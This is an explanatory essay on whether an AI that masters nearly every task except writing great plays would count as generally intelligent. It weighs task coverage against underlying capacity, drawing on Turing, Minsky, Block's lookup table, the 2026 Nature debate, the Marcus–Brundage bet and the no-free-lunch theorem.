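# Would an AI that can do everything except write great plays be generally intelligent?

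## What does the thought experiment ask?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can handle a wide range of problems, usually judged against human ability. The term caught on among computer scientists who disliked the narrowing of their field in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that they felt colleagues were putting too much effort into single tasks, such as chess, and neglecting the goal of broadly capable machines. Researchers still dispute how broad an AI's abilities must be to count as general, and a simple thought experiment illustrates the dispute.

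Suppose an AI proves theorems, writes software, diagnoses illness and runs a business, all of it well. It solves nearly every problem people give it, except that it writes poor plays. Is this AI generally intelligent?

Some people will readily say yes, because they cannot see how anything could do all that without general intelligence. Others will say no, because a general intelligence could have applied itself to drama as it did to medicine. They will conclude that this system must be a very large collection of narrow skills that happens not to include playwriting.

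The thought experiment combines the question of whether mastering many tasks is enough for general intelligence with the question of whether a single gap rules it out. Anyone who thinks the AI's successes are enough must also think that its inability to write great plays doesn't rule out general intelligence. But someone can consistently answer no to both questions, and would then need other evidence, such as how the system gets its results or how it learns something new.

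People already debate whether real AI systems are generally intelligent. In 2026, four researchers, two of them philosophers, argued in *Nature* that existing AI is generally intelligent by reasonable standards, as Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

### Lists of what a thinking machine must do

The thought experiment has no canonical author, but there are related ideas. People have been listing what a machine must do to count as intelligent for about as long as there have been computers, and these lists quite often include literature.

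The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), who was also answering a demand that a machine write a sonnet, described what he called arguments from various disabilities. People who make these arguments grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insist that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. Turing thought these people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and each good for only one very limited purpose. The playwriting case is similar in that the AI can do everything except one thing, but Turing's opponents were making a prediction, which a machine could have refuted by doing X. In the thought experiment, everyone accepts that the AI can't write great plays, and the disagreement is over what follows from that.

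Twenty years later Marvin Minsky, one of the leading AI researchers at MIT, offered a list as a forecast. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine about a robot in California, quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. It would be able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and a few months after that have powers beyond calculation. Other researchers told Darrach that 15 years was more like it. (The article also gives Turing's first name as Ronald, so some caution about its quotations is in order.)

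No such machine had appeared by the end of 1978, but the forecast's treatment of literature is still useful. Minsky's average machine can read Shakespeare, but presumably couldn't write anything comparable until it reached the genius stage. By then, on Minsky's account, it would already have had general intelligence for some months.

Other researchers treated success at a single task as a sign of general intelligence. According to *What is AGI?*, an explainer from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. They cautioned that there might be a trick to chess, a device as unlike human thinking as the wheel is unlike the leg. Machines later beat the best human players, but AGI did not follow.

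Later proposals test a wider range of abilities. MIRI describes a "robot college student test", in which a machine enrols at a university and earns a degree, and an "employment test", in which machines must be able to do economically important jobs. The AI in the thought experiment would probably pass both, unless the degree had to be in drama or the jobs included playwriting.

The closest real counterpart to this thought experiment is a bet made on 30 December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out their ten tasks, which include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, writing Pulitzer-level books and writing Oscar-level screenplays. Brundage, the optimist, wins if AI can do eight of the ten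 by the end of 2027. Both men agreed that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI, so a system could fail at both the books and the screenplays and still provide that evidence. They also ruled out using ten completely separate systems, so the number of successes was not quite all they cared about.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander worried that the bet's terms would let Marcus claim victory over the optimists if an AI made a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but fell just short of writing a Pulitzer-quality book. Failing at the book alone would not lose Brundage the bet, since nine other tasks would remain. But Alexander's worry is a practical form of the thought experiment's second question, which is how much one literary failure should count against a scientific triumph.

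### Coverage and capacity

General intelligence is the ability to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. This wording is adapted from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence. *On the definition of intelligence* (2020) points out that, on this definition, a system that can solve many tasks ranks above a system that can solve only one. People disagree about whether "wide" should mean "every". The researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *General intelligence test*, treats generality as a matter of degree, arguing that individual people are stupid in many domains and that groups of people with computers are stupid in fewer.

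A task is narrow if somebody can specify it and a system can master it without being able to do unrelated tasks. Chess turned out to be narrow, which surprised several people who had thought hard about it.

Task coverage is the share of a stated set of tasks that a system can do to a stated standard, so it depends on both the set and the standard. If a list of 100 tasks includes "write a good play" once and the AI can do everything else on the list, its coverage is 99 percent. If someone replaces that entry with ten, for tragedy, farce, radio drama and so on, coverage falls to 99 out of 109, or about 91 percent, even though the AI hasn't changed.

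A gap is a task or domain in which a system performs far below its own level elsewhere, so an AI that is bad at everything has no gaps. In another essay, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Armstrong scores imaginary minds from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence. A mind that scores (100, 5, 5) is a specialist with one strength. The AI that cannot write plays is more like a (100, 100, 5), but with many more scores of 100.

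With those terms in place, the word "general" still has two readings, and much of the disagreement comes from people using different ones.

On the coverage reading, "general" describes how much a system can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". The AI in the thought experiment easily meets that definition, because plays make up a tiny part of paid work. Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposed grading systems by level of performance and by whether they are narrow or general, and chose to consider what a system does rather than how it does it. Scientific American notes that their scheme doesn't specify which tasks count, or how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one. Someone who takes the coverage reading therefore needs a threshold before judging the AI,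 and that threshold is partly a matter of choice.

On the capacity reading, "general" describes whatever in the system produces the coverage. MIRI illustrates this with an imaginary "Kludge AI", in which engineers clumsily join the best narrow programs into one system. It is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. MIRI says it lacks general intelligence because it would not necessarily be able to solve fairly arbitrary problems or carry what it learned in one domain over to another. A LessWrong commenter on the essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* credits the researcher Steve Byrnes with the idea that AGI is about being able to figure out things you do not know how to do, rather than already knowing how to do lots of things.

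The Kludge AI is an easy case because it is terrible at most tasks, so it also fails on coverage. The playwriting case is harder because coverage is nearly complete. If the AI is a kludge, it has an enormous number of parts, and its users may never have noticed that the parts are separate.

The significance of the bad plays depends on which reading we use. They barely reduce the AI's coverage, since it can do everything else. If we care about capacity, they are a clue to how the AI works internally, which could turn out to mean a great deal or nothing at all.

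Some people doubt that any such capacity exists. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, "artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities work against each other. If she is right, we can sensibly ask only about coverage. Armstrong accepts that general intelligence is possible, and he mentions that one could build a good generalist by networking specialists together, which would make the readings harder to tell apart. But he isn't confident that very different specialists would combine well. In a toy example, he supposes that joining a (100, 5, 5) to a (5, 100, 5) yields only a (21, 21, 5). This matters here because running a business takes more than one skill. It involves deciding how much time to give the lawyers, the customers and the accounts, and a group of separate experts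 won't necessarily include one who can decide that.

### Three things the case leaves open

The thought experiment leaves out at least three details that change the answer: how bad the AI's plays are, why they are bad, and what else it writes badly.

The thought experiment depends first on how good the plays must be. A "poor" play might be competent but forgettable, or it might not be recognisable as a play at all. Requiring *great* plays sets a much higher bar. If "great" means Shakespeare's level, where informed judges would rank the plays with the best ever written, almost every human fails, including most professional playwrights. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that a definition of AGI that requires anything any human can do in effect demands genius, and so excludes most people, who are our standard examples of general intelligence. One reply under the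 essay argues that the interesting things humanity does depend on abilities most humans lack, so a definition most humans meet is useless. That may be a good reason to care more about exceptional AI, but it does not show that ordinary people lack general intelligence.

Minsky returned to this subject in *Why People Think Computers Can't* in 1982, some years after the machine he had forecast was due. He argued that we have no hope of explaining how Beethoven wrote great symphonies until we can explain how ordinary people write ordinary ones. He thought that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation already has most of the mental power of the greatest thinkers, and that everyone who can tell a story shares, to a degree, a composer's command of large forms. If so, an AI that writes competent plays has most of what matters, while one that cannot write a play at all lacks something most people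 have. Minsky was speculating, and he allowed that a small early advantage in learning how to learn could grow into what looks like a difference in kind.

The thought experiment also leaves open why the AI cannot write great plays. Its makers may have kept plays out of its training material, leaving it like a clever person who has never been to the theatre. Or it may have read every play, practised, received good notes from directors, and still be unable to do it. Between these cases is an AI that can learn to write plays but needs vastly more practice than a person would. In their bet, Marcus and Brundage permit some tailoring of a system to a task, because nobody expects a human to write an Oscar-level screenplay without ever having seen a movie. They cap this help at roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, so that a system built from scratch for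 one job would not qualify.

The last detail is how widely the AI fails. An AI that writes fine novels and hopeless plays seems to have trouble with something local, such as what an audience can follow in real time. An AI that fails at all literature may have a poor grasp of people, so we would want to know how it handles patients and customers. In the bet, an AI that fails only at screenplays still completes nine of the ten tasks. If it also fails at books, it completes eight, which is just enough. If it fails at the short biographies and obituaries on the list as well, it completes seven, and Brundage owes $20,000.

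| Detail | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Writes competent plays but not great ones | Cannot write a play at all |
| Cause | Has never had plays to learn from | Cannot learn to write them |
| Width | Fails at plays only | Fails at all literature |

The choices combine into eight different AIs, and the left-hand column does not always describe the milder failure. An AI that writes competent plays without ever having had a play to learn from has done something remarkable, which looks more like evidence for general intelligence than against it. An AI that writes competent plays but cannot learn to write great ones is in the position of most human playwrights. The strangest of the eight writes good novels, full of good dialogue, but cannot write a play at all or learn to.

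## Does success on many tasks show general intelligence?

The fullest recent case that success on many tasks shows general intelligence is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which argues that generally intelligent AI already exists. The paper begins with a common definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". The word "almost" leaves room for an AI that cannot write great plays. The paper adds that such a system needs both breadth, meaning ability across domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. It gives no exact threshold for either, but offers clear examples. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it, however good it is at sums.

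The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) objects in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that this definition is circular, because people usually call a task cognitive when it requires intelligence. The clear cases partly avoid this problem, since we can agree about the person and the calculator without first defining "cognitive".

Chen and three colleagues reach their conclusion by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever possible explanation best accounts for the facts. We judge other people's understanding the same way. We conclude that a coworker understands tax law by talking to her and watching her handle a few awkward cases, until the evidence adds up, though no single conversation proves it. In the passages that Daily Nous quotes, the researchers ask for the same standard for machines, and say that we credit individual people with general intelligence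 on much weaker evidence than we already have for language models.

Erika Johnson describes three tiers of evidence in her account of the article by Chen and his co-authors, published by their university. At the Turing-test tier, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and his co-authors judged in February 2026 that the leading models had reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, since few humans reach it.

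The AI in the thought experiment would do at least as well as those models, but whether its weakness at playwriting matters depends on how bad its plays are. Competent creative work belongs to the expert tier, so an AI that can't write a passable scene lacks some of the evidence for expert-level ability. Writing as well as Shakespeare seems to belong with the revolutionary breakthroughs, so failing to do that wouldn't count against the AI.

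The four researchers spend much of their argument on what general intelligence does not require. A system need not be perfect, since human experts make mistakes. Nor must it master every task, work like a human brain or be superintelligent. Humans couldn't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but nobody counts that against human intelligence. The researchers also say a body is unnecessary, because Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not suffer when he could communicate almost only through text and synthesised speech. They do not require fast learning, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. They do not require autonomy either, and give the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when asked.

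Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, objects to the example of an oracle that only waits for questions. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, the oracle falls short, and calling it an oracle merely asserts that it doesn't. Transfer is the condition that matters most for the playwriting AI. An oracle might answer a medical question and a legal one from connected knowledge or from two separate stores of answers, and we could not tell which by counting its correct answers.

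Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that the article's standard seems to change. The article first measures AI against the tasks humans can do, but later calls it anthropocentric to require that an AI have a body, although humans use their bodies for some of those tasks. The objection seems right, but it doesn't defeat the argument. An author who says "almost all" tasks can count both football and great drama as failures and still reach the same conclusion.

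In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued for a similar conclusion. They compared the language models of the day with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general-purpose. They thought that models such as ChatGPT were already general too, since they could handle many topics, tasks and languages and could work with pictures as well as text.

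Their main argument, however, is that a general system can do tasks its designers never envisioned, while a narrow one does the tasks its engineers had in mind, and training it on more such tasks only produces a bigger narrow system. As an example, they invent the "equiantonym", a pair of opposites with the same number of letters, such as *give* and *take*, and suggest asking a model for some. This is a better argument than a count of successes, which might only reflect long preparation. But they claim competence only at information tasks that people can pose and answer in language, and only where performance can be measured. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how great a play is, so their claim may not cover playwriting.

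### Who chose the tasks?

People who claim that an AI is general often also choose the tasks meant to show it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones (2026) examines how much this matters. He groups definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, then tests against each group the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

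The claim can succeed on definitions based on task performance, provided everyone accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. On definitions based on economic value, we can't judge it until we have evidence about how many workers AI can replace. It fails on definitions that require an adult's whole range of mental abilities or the ability to learn unfamiliar skills. These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and some of the low scores behind them have since risen a great deal, so they don't tell us how today's systems would fare. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, and he says that independent evaluators still need to try the method. But the scores don't affect his diagnosis that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that someone who can add or remove tasks after seeing the results can get nearly any verdict.

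Aguilera Briones suggests an optimist might reply that if a system already does most of what an educated adult gets paid to do, demanding that it also solve contrived puzzles is just moving the goalposts the other way. He grants that this has force, but points out that it is an argument for preferring one definition to another. He thinks people should make that argument openly instead of leaving it implicit in their choice of tasks.

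A related complaint is that defenders of AI set the standard low when it suits them. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, Brian Leiter (2026) asked readers of his philosophy blog about the *Nature* article. One reader objected to the argument that AI need not match physicists at physics and number theorists at number theory because no human has mastered both. The reader pointed out that no human has an AI's memory, data or energy supply either, and compared the argument to firing a projectile from a huge cannon along a path beside a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. This is a fair point about who deserves admiration, but it doesn't bear much on generality, since general intelligence might require a lot of energy.

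Training to the test is a more serious problem. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus reply to the *Nature* article that developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves, or on artificial data that closely resembles them, and that the models then do worse in real settings that differ only modestly. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, on the other side of the debate, had already conceded a similar point. We can usually assume that a person who passes a law exam can also handle related questions that weren't on it, but a model tuned to the exam may have passed without that ability.

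Drawing tasks at random stops anyone from choosing favourable ones, and it lets a fairly short exam support a strong conclusion about coverage. Suppose an examiner writes down a large set of tasks, draws 300 at random, and the AI does all 300 well. If the AI failed at 1 percent of the whole set, its chance of succeeding at all 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 percent, and a higher failure rate would make that chance even smaller. A statistician could therefore put the failure rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

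Passing the same exam is very weak evidence that the AI can do every task. If the AI fails only one task in a set of 10,000, a random sample of 300 will leave that task out 97 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of including it, the examiner would need to set 9,500 tasks. The exam is much more likely to reveal a weakness that affects many tasks.

| Tasks the AI fails, out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 random tasks miss all of them |
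|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 300 | about 0.01% |

If literature made up 3 percent of the set of tasks, the exam would almost certainly reveal an AI's failure at all literature. But an AI that failed only at plays could easily get a perfect score, and the examiner would wrongly believe it had no gaps.

A lottery also doesn't entirely remove the choice of tasks, because somebody still has to write the set it draws from, and the 1 percent figure holds only for that set.

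### A table with all the answers

Even a perfect score on every task doesn't show how the system achieved it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described an imaginary machine that gives sensible answers to everything but has no intelligence at all. He was arguing against defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

1. Take every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour or less. English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings is finite, though enormous.
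2. Keep only the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. A large and clever team does the sorting, over a long time and with a very large grant. To keep the replies consistent, the team might imagine what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. Store these conversations in the machine.
4. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence.
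5. When the interrogator responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types out the fourth. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

Block also gives a more compact version, in which the conversations form a branching tree with a single stored reply to each thing the interrogator might say. In both versions the machine converses well, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a member of the team thought of the pun and stored it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but we can't judge his own skill at chess from those games.

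Block thinks a machine can be intelligent without working like a human. He imagines Martians whose minds process information quite differently from ours, but who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He rules out only certain ways of producing answers, such as looking them up.

The team could add great plays to the table as easily as anything else, by hiring a great playwright. If it left them out, the machine would behave just like the AI in the thought experiment. But adding the plays wouldn't make the machine intelligent, so their absence can't be the reason it isn't intelligent.

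In a 2026 comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used the lookup table against the *Nature* article. He argued that a big enough table could do all the typed tasks that a human can do, so the article's definition of general intelligence fails. He also answered the charge that people hold machines to a higher standard than each other. An inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, he said, and we know that other people have human brains and usually aren't cheating with a phone. In his example, a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but a shopper who knew that many people were making convincing fake apples would be right to want more evidence. He would find intelligence more plausible in a silicon-based alien than in an AI that behaved the same way, because the alien would presumably have evolved,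 as we did.

The usual objection to the table is its size. Block calculates this from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of those make sense, and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, there are 10^15 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 10^1500, possible strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

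Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity to answer sensibly, no machine, however impractical, could have that capacity without being intelligent. He adds that a smaller version might be feasible, perhaps using the 850 words of Basic English and some conversational tricks, but admits that the tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

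I take this to settle the matter against the definition and to leave the inference largely intact. That sentence

 about "almost all cognitive tasks" can't define general intelligence if an unintelligent table could satisfy it. An inference from evidence can survive a merely possible counterexample, though. It is logically possible that a colleague memorised every answer she will ever give about tax law, and we are still right to conclude that she understands it. No table of the required size could fit in a data centre, or in the universe, so a real system that answers this widely must be doing something other than looking up stored conversations.

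Maudlin accepts the point about size but calls it irrelevant. He says that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, it is an open question how big such a system has to be, and that language models prove it can be quite small. But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which the *Nature* article disputes.

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that even the lookup table is obviously unintelligent. If scientists built a working computer model of a human mind, engineers could use automatic procedures to work out all its replies in advance and store them, making the program faster. No programmer would have thought of the puns in those replies. If the original program was intelligent, McDermott sees no reason to deny the same intelligence to the optimised version, though it has a shorter lifespan.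 Someone could answer that the thinking took place while the engineers' procedures were filling the table. Either way, Block's explanation that all the cleverness belongs to the programmers does not hold for every table.

The huge number of possible conversations also supports answering yes. In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a short test can reveal a lot if the examiner may ask about anything. Nobody can prepare separately for every question, so a system that handles a few unpredictable ones can very probably handle many others. He compared this to a quick test for great cities, which a city passes if a visitor on a randomly chosen day can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat quenelles for lunch. A city that passes almost certainly has much more to offer. A small town could cheat by hiring an orchestra and a chef, but only if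 it knew what was on the test.

Dennett's reasoning supports the claim that an AI has a wide range of abilities, but not that it has every ability. A city with the orchestra, the Rembrandt and the quenelles probably has good dentists, but it might not have a zoo.

Feser thinks no test of this kind could help, because he denies that the question is about the best explanation of the evidence. We know that stage magicians aren't doing real magic, however good the show is, because they use sleight of hand. Similarly, he argues, computers can only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. If he is right, an AI that wrote better plays than Shakespeare would be no more intelligent than one that wrote none, and the playwriting gap is irrelevant. But the analogy works only if we already know that computation can't produce real intelligence,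 as we know that sleight of hand can't produce real magic. That claim about computation is in dispute, and Feser has to establish it by a separate argument about meaning.

Differences in method often show up in behaviour if someone looks closely enough. Marcus and his co-authors describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often gave the same ratings, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway. A test that recorded only the final ratings would have scored the two as equally able. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, similarly argues that the lookup table's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

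### Many specialists in one system

A system that is not a lookup table could still be a large collection of narrow skills. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services, which he called "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a particular kind of job, such as translating, designing circuits or diagnosing disease, and no single agent with its own goals has to run them all. In his account, researchers automate more and more of their own work, including the development of new services, until the services cover practically everything people want done.

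A customer might never notice the difference between a collection of separate programs and one very able mind. Someone who asks for a contract and then a diagnosis gets both, without seeing that different programs supplied them. Drexler still considered the whole range of services a form of general intelligence, because it includes a service that develops other services. If such a system had no playwriting service, a customer could ask it to make one. If it failed, that would show a weakness in its ability to develop services, as well as the lack of a playwriting service.

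People were already making similar arguments about Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. One participant in an online discussion asked why everyone called Watson narrow when the list of occupations it might take on kept growing. He suggested that if it were connected to a self-driving car, it could make small talk, advise on a suspicious skin lesion, review the passenger's investments and help fix a smartphone during the ride.

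The sceptics replied that Watson couldn't plan for an unfamiliar kind of problem, or even play the board game Parcheesi, unless a human wrote a new module for it. One of them compared it to a language centre connected to a memory, which might some day be a component of a general AI. The two sides were using the two readings of "general". Watson's defender judged generality by how many jobs Watson could do, while the sceptics judged it by whether Watson could take on a new job without a human programming it to.

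Language models seem to have settled that argument in favour of generality, since the same model can discuss Parcheesi and skin lesions without a new module for each. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng accepts that they are more general than earlier AI, but says that much of their improvement still comes task by task. The first models became so broad by training on the public web, which covers an enormous range of topics. Once developers had used nearly all of it, progress took more work. To improve a model at a particular programming language, or in a niche of healthcare or finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of relevant data, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks repeatedly.

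If Ng is right, a model's range of skills depends partly on which subjects its developers have worked on so far, and it could lack a skill only because nobody has put in the work yet. The AI researcher François Chollet makes the related point that developers can give a model skill at a task by supplying data. Ng still thinks the models generalise to a degree, so he doesn't see them as collections of unconnected parts, and he expects this piecemeal work to keep producing rapid progress.

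An AI system's failures sometimes suggest that it was assembled from separate components. A commenter on Leiter's blog reported in early 2026 that language models could draw a decent possum and add the requested number of labels, but that the label "ear" might point to a foot. Another commenter, who works on computer vision, thought the likely cause was that developers had trained the language and vision components separately and combined them afterwards. He was partly guessing, because the leading laboratories no longer publish how they do this, and he expected the problem to disappear within one to three years. It is still a useful example of what to look for, because each component was good at its own job and the failure occurred where the task needed both.

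None of this counts against machines if human minds are much the same, and in some ways they are. A stroke can take away a person's speech but leave much of her other thinking intact, which suggests that brains have specialised parts too. Schools also teach one subject at a time, with a lot of practice on narrow exercises. The philosopher P. D. Magnus argues in *Turing cycles* that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities rather than one thing. He therefore thinks the question in the *Nature* article's title has no single answer, because AI has human-level intelligence in one sense and lacks it in another.

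So having parts, or learning piece by piece, isn't enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence. Ng points to a difference that may matter more. A typical person has seen far less text than a leading model but can still generalise to a far wider range of tasks. People can also often decide that they need a new skill and learn it, whereas in his account developers make many of those decisions for the model.

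### What the successes establish

On the coverage reading, an AI's successes directly determine whether it is generally intelligent, regardless of how it works internally. This requires people to have first agreed on the tasks, the standard and the threshold.

On the capacity reading, some successes are much stronger evidence of general intelligence than others. Suppose that a bundle of specialists and a system with a real general capacity both succeed 99 percent of the time at tasks their makers prepared them for. Then even thousands of successes at such tasks give us no reason to favour one explanation over the other. But suppose that on tasks nobody prepared them for, the bundle succeeds 20 percent of the time and the general system 90 percent. The bundle then has a 0.03 percent chance of succeeding at five such tasks in a row, while the general system has a 59 percent chance, so five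 successes are about 1,800 times as likely if the system is general. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the five tasks are independent. Still, it shows how a few successes at unfamiliar tasks can be stronger evidence than any number at familiar ones. Testing systems in unfamiliar domains, as Armstrong proposes, has the same advantage.

A bundle that included Drexler's service for developing new services might also pass this test. If it did, it could work out how to do things it had never done, which is what people who hold the capacity reading want. It's hard to see why they should object to its having parts.

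In practice, it is hard to tell whether a task is new to a language model. One commenter on Leiter's blog argued that these models only interpolate, or fill in between examples they have already seen, though he added that most human work does too, even in science. Another replied that the distinction is hard to apply outside toy examples. A model's inputs can vary in so many ways at once that virtually anything new falls outside the earlier examples by some measure, and nobody can say exactly what the training data covers when it includes a good part of the internet. An examiner may therefore struggle to find five tasks that the AI's makers never prepared for.

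## Does general intelligence require being able to do everything?

If general intelligence means succeeding at every task of some kind, then no run of successes can prove it, and one failure disproves it. Some definitions have this form. One popular wording, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, describes a machine that "could successfully perform any intellectual task that a human being can". On that definition, the case against the playwriting AI is short:

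1. A generally intelligent system can do any intellectual task that a human being can.
2. Writing a great play is an intellectual task, and a few human beings have done it.
3. The AI cannot write a great play.

It follows that the AI is not generally intelligent. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all three steps has to accept the conclusion.

This conclusion establishes little about the AI, though, since a pocket calculator also lacks general intelligence on this definition. The AI could have one flexible ability with a single gap, or a large collection of narrow skills, and it would fail the definition either way. The thought experiment grants the third step and hardly anyone disputes the second, so the argument depends on whether we should accept the definition in the first.

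### Every possible problem

The most ambitious definitions of general intelligence require a system that can solve any problem, without reference to humans. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that such definitions are either impossible to satisfy or empty.

A definition of general intelligence that requires an AI to solve every problem is impossible to satisfy, because some problems are uncomputable, which means that no program can solve every instance of them. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always get this right. Suppose an AI could. A programmer could then write a program that uses the AI to predict whether the program itself will stop, and then does the opposite. If the AI predicts that the program will stop, the program runs for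 ever, and if the AI predicts that it will run for ever, it stops, so the AI is wrong either way. More training wouldn't help, because the programmer can write such a program for any AI that always gives an answer.

We could instead restrict the class to problems that some system could solve. Majumdar objects that the definition's content then lies entirely in the restriction, and that "universal problem solver" becomes a new name for competence in a limited domain. We do learn nothing from such a definition until someone specifies which problems are included, but that doesn't make it empty, because some limited domains are much broader than others. Chess is a limited domain, and so is everything that human beings can do with their minds, yet a system that had mastered all of human thought would be vastly more general than one that had mastered only chess.

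Kurzweil's definition is restricted in this way, mainly by the words "that a human being can." Because of those words, it doesn't require an AI to solve the halting problem, which no human being is known to be able to solve.

### No free lunch

Critics of universal definitions often cite a second mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses it to argue that any definition of AGI covering everything computable is infeasible.

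Wolpert and Macready proved the theorem in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). It applies to algorithms that search for a good solution by testing possibilities one at a time, never testing the same one twice. Any two such algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems, even if one chooses at random.

A case with four boxes in a row shows how this works. Each box either holds a prize or is empty, which makes 16 possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and wants to find as many prizes as possible. Consider two rules, both of which start with box 2:

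- The neighbour rule bets that prizes sit together. If box 2 holds a prize, it opens box 1 next, and otherwise box 3.
- The distance rule bets that prizes sit apart. If box 2 holds a prize, it opens box 4 next, and otherwise box 1.

| Arrangements | Average prizes, neighbour rule | Average prizes, distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two prizes, side by side (3 arrangements) | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Two prizes, apart (3 arrangements) | 0.67 | 1.33 |
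| All others (10 arrangements) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each rule gains where its assumption is right and loses exactly as much where it is wrong. No rule could beat an average of 1.00 over all 16 arrangements, because the first box opened gives no clue about the others. Whatever box 2 contains, half of the arrangements still possible have a prize in box 1, and the same is true of boxes 3 and 4.

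This depends on all 16 arrangements being equally likely. If prizes in our world usually sit together, the neighbour rule is better. Wolpert and Macready wrote that nobody's practical problems are spread evenly over all the possibilities, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, repeats that the theorems are not an argument for assuming an even spread.

According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all algorithms tie on a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. For the boxes, this means that shuffling the contents of any arrangement in the set always produces an arrangement that is also in the set. The three side-by-side arrangements fail this condition, since swapping the contents of boxes 2 and 4 can separate two neighbouring prizes. By Igel and Toussaint's formula,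 only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of the 16 arrangements meet it. They add that sets of real problems are unlikely to meet it, because in most real problems similar solutions have fairly similar results.

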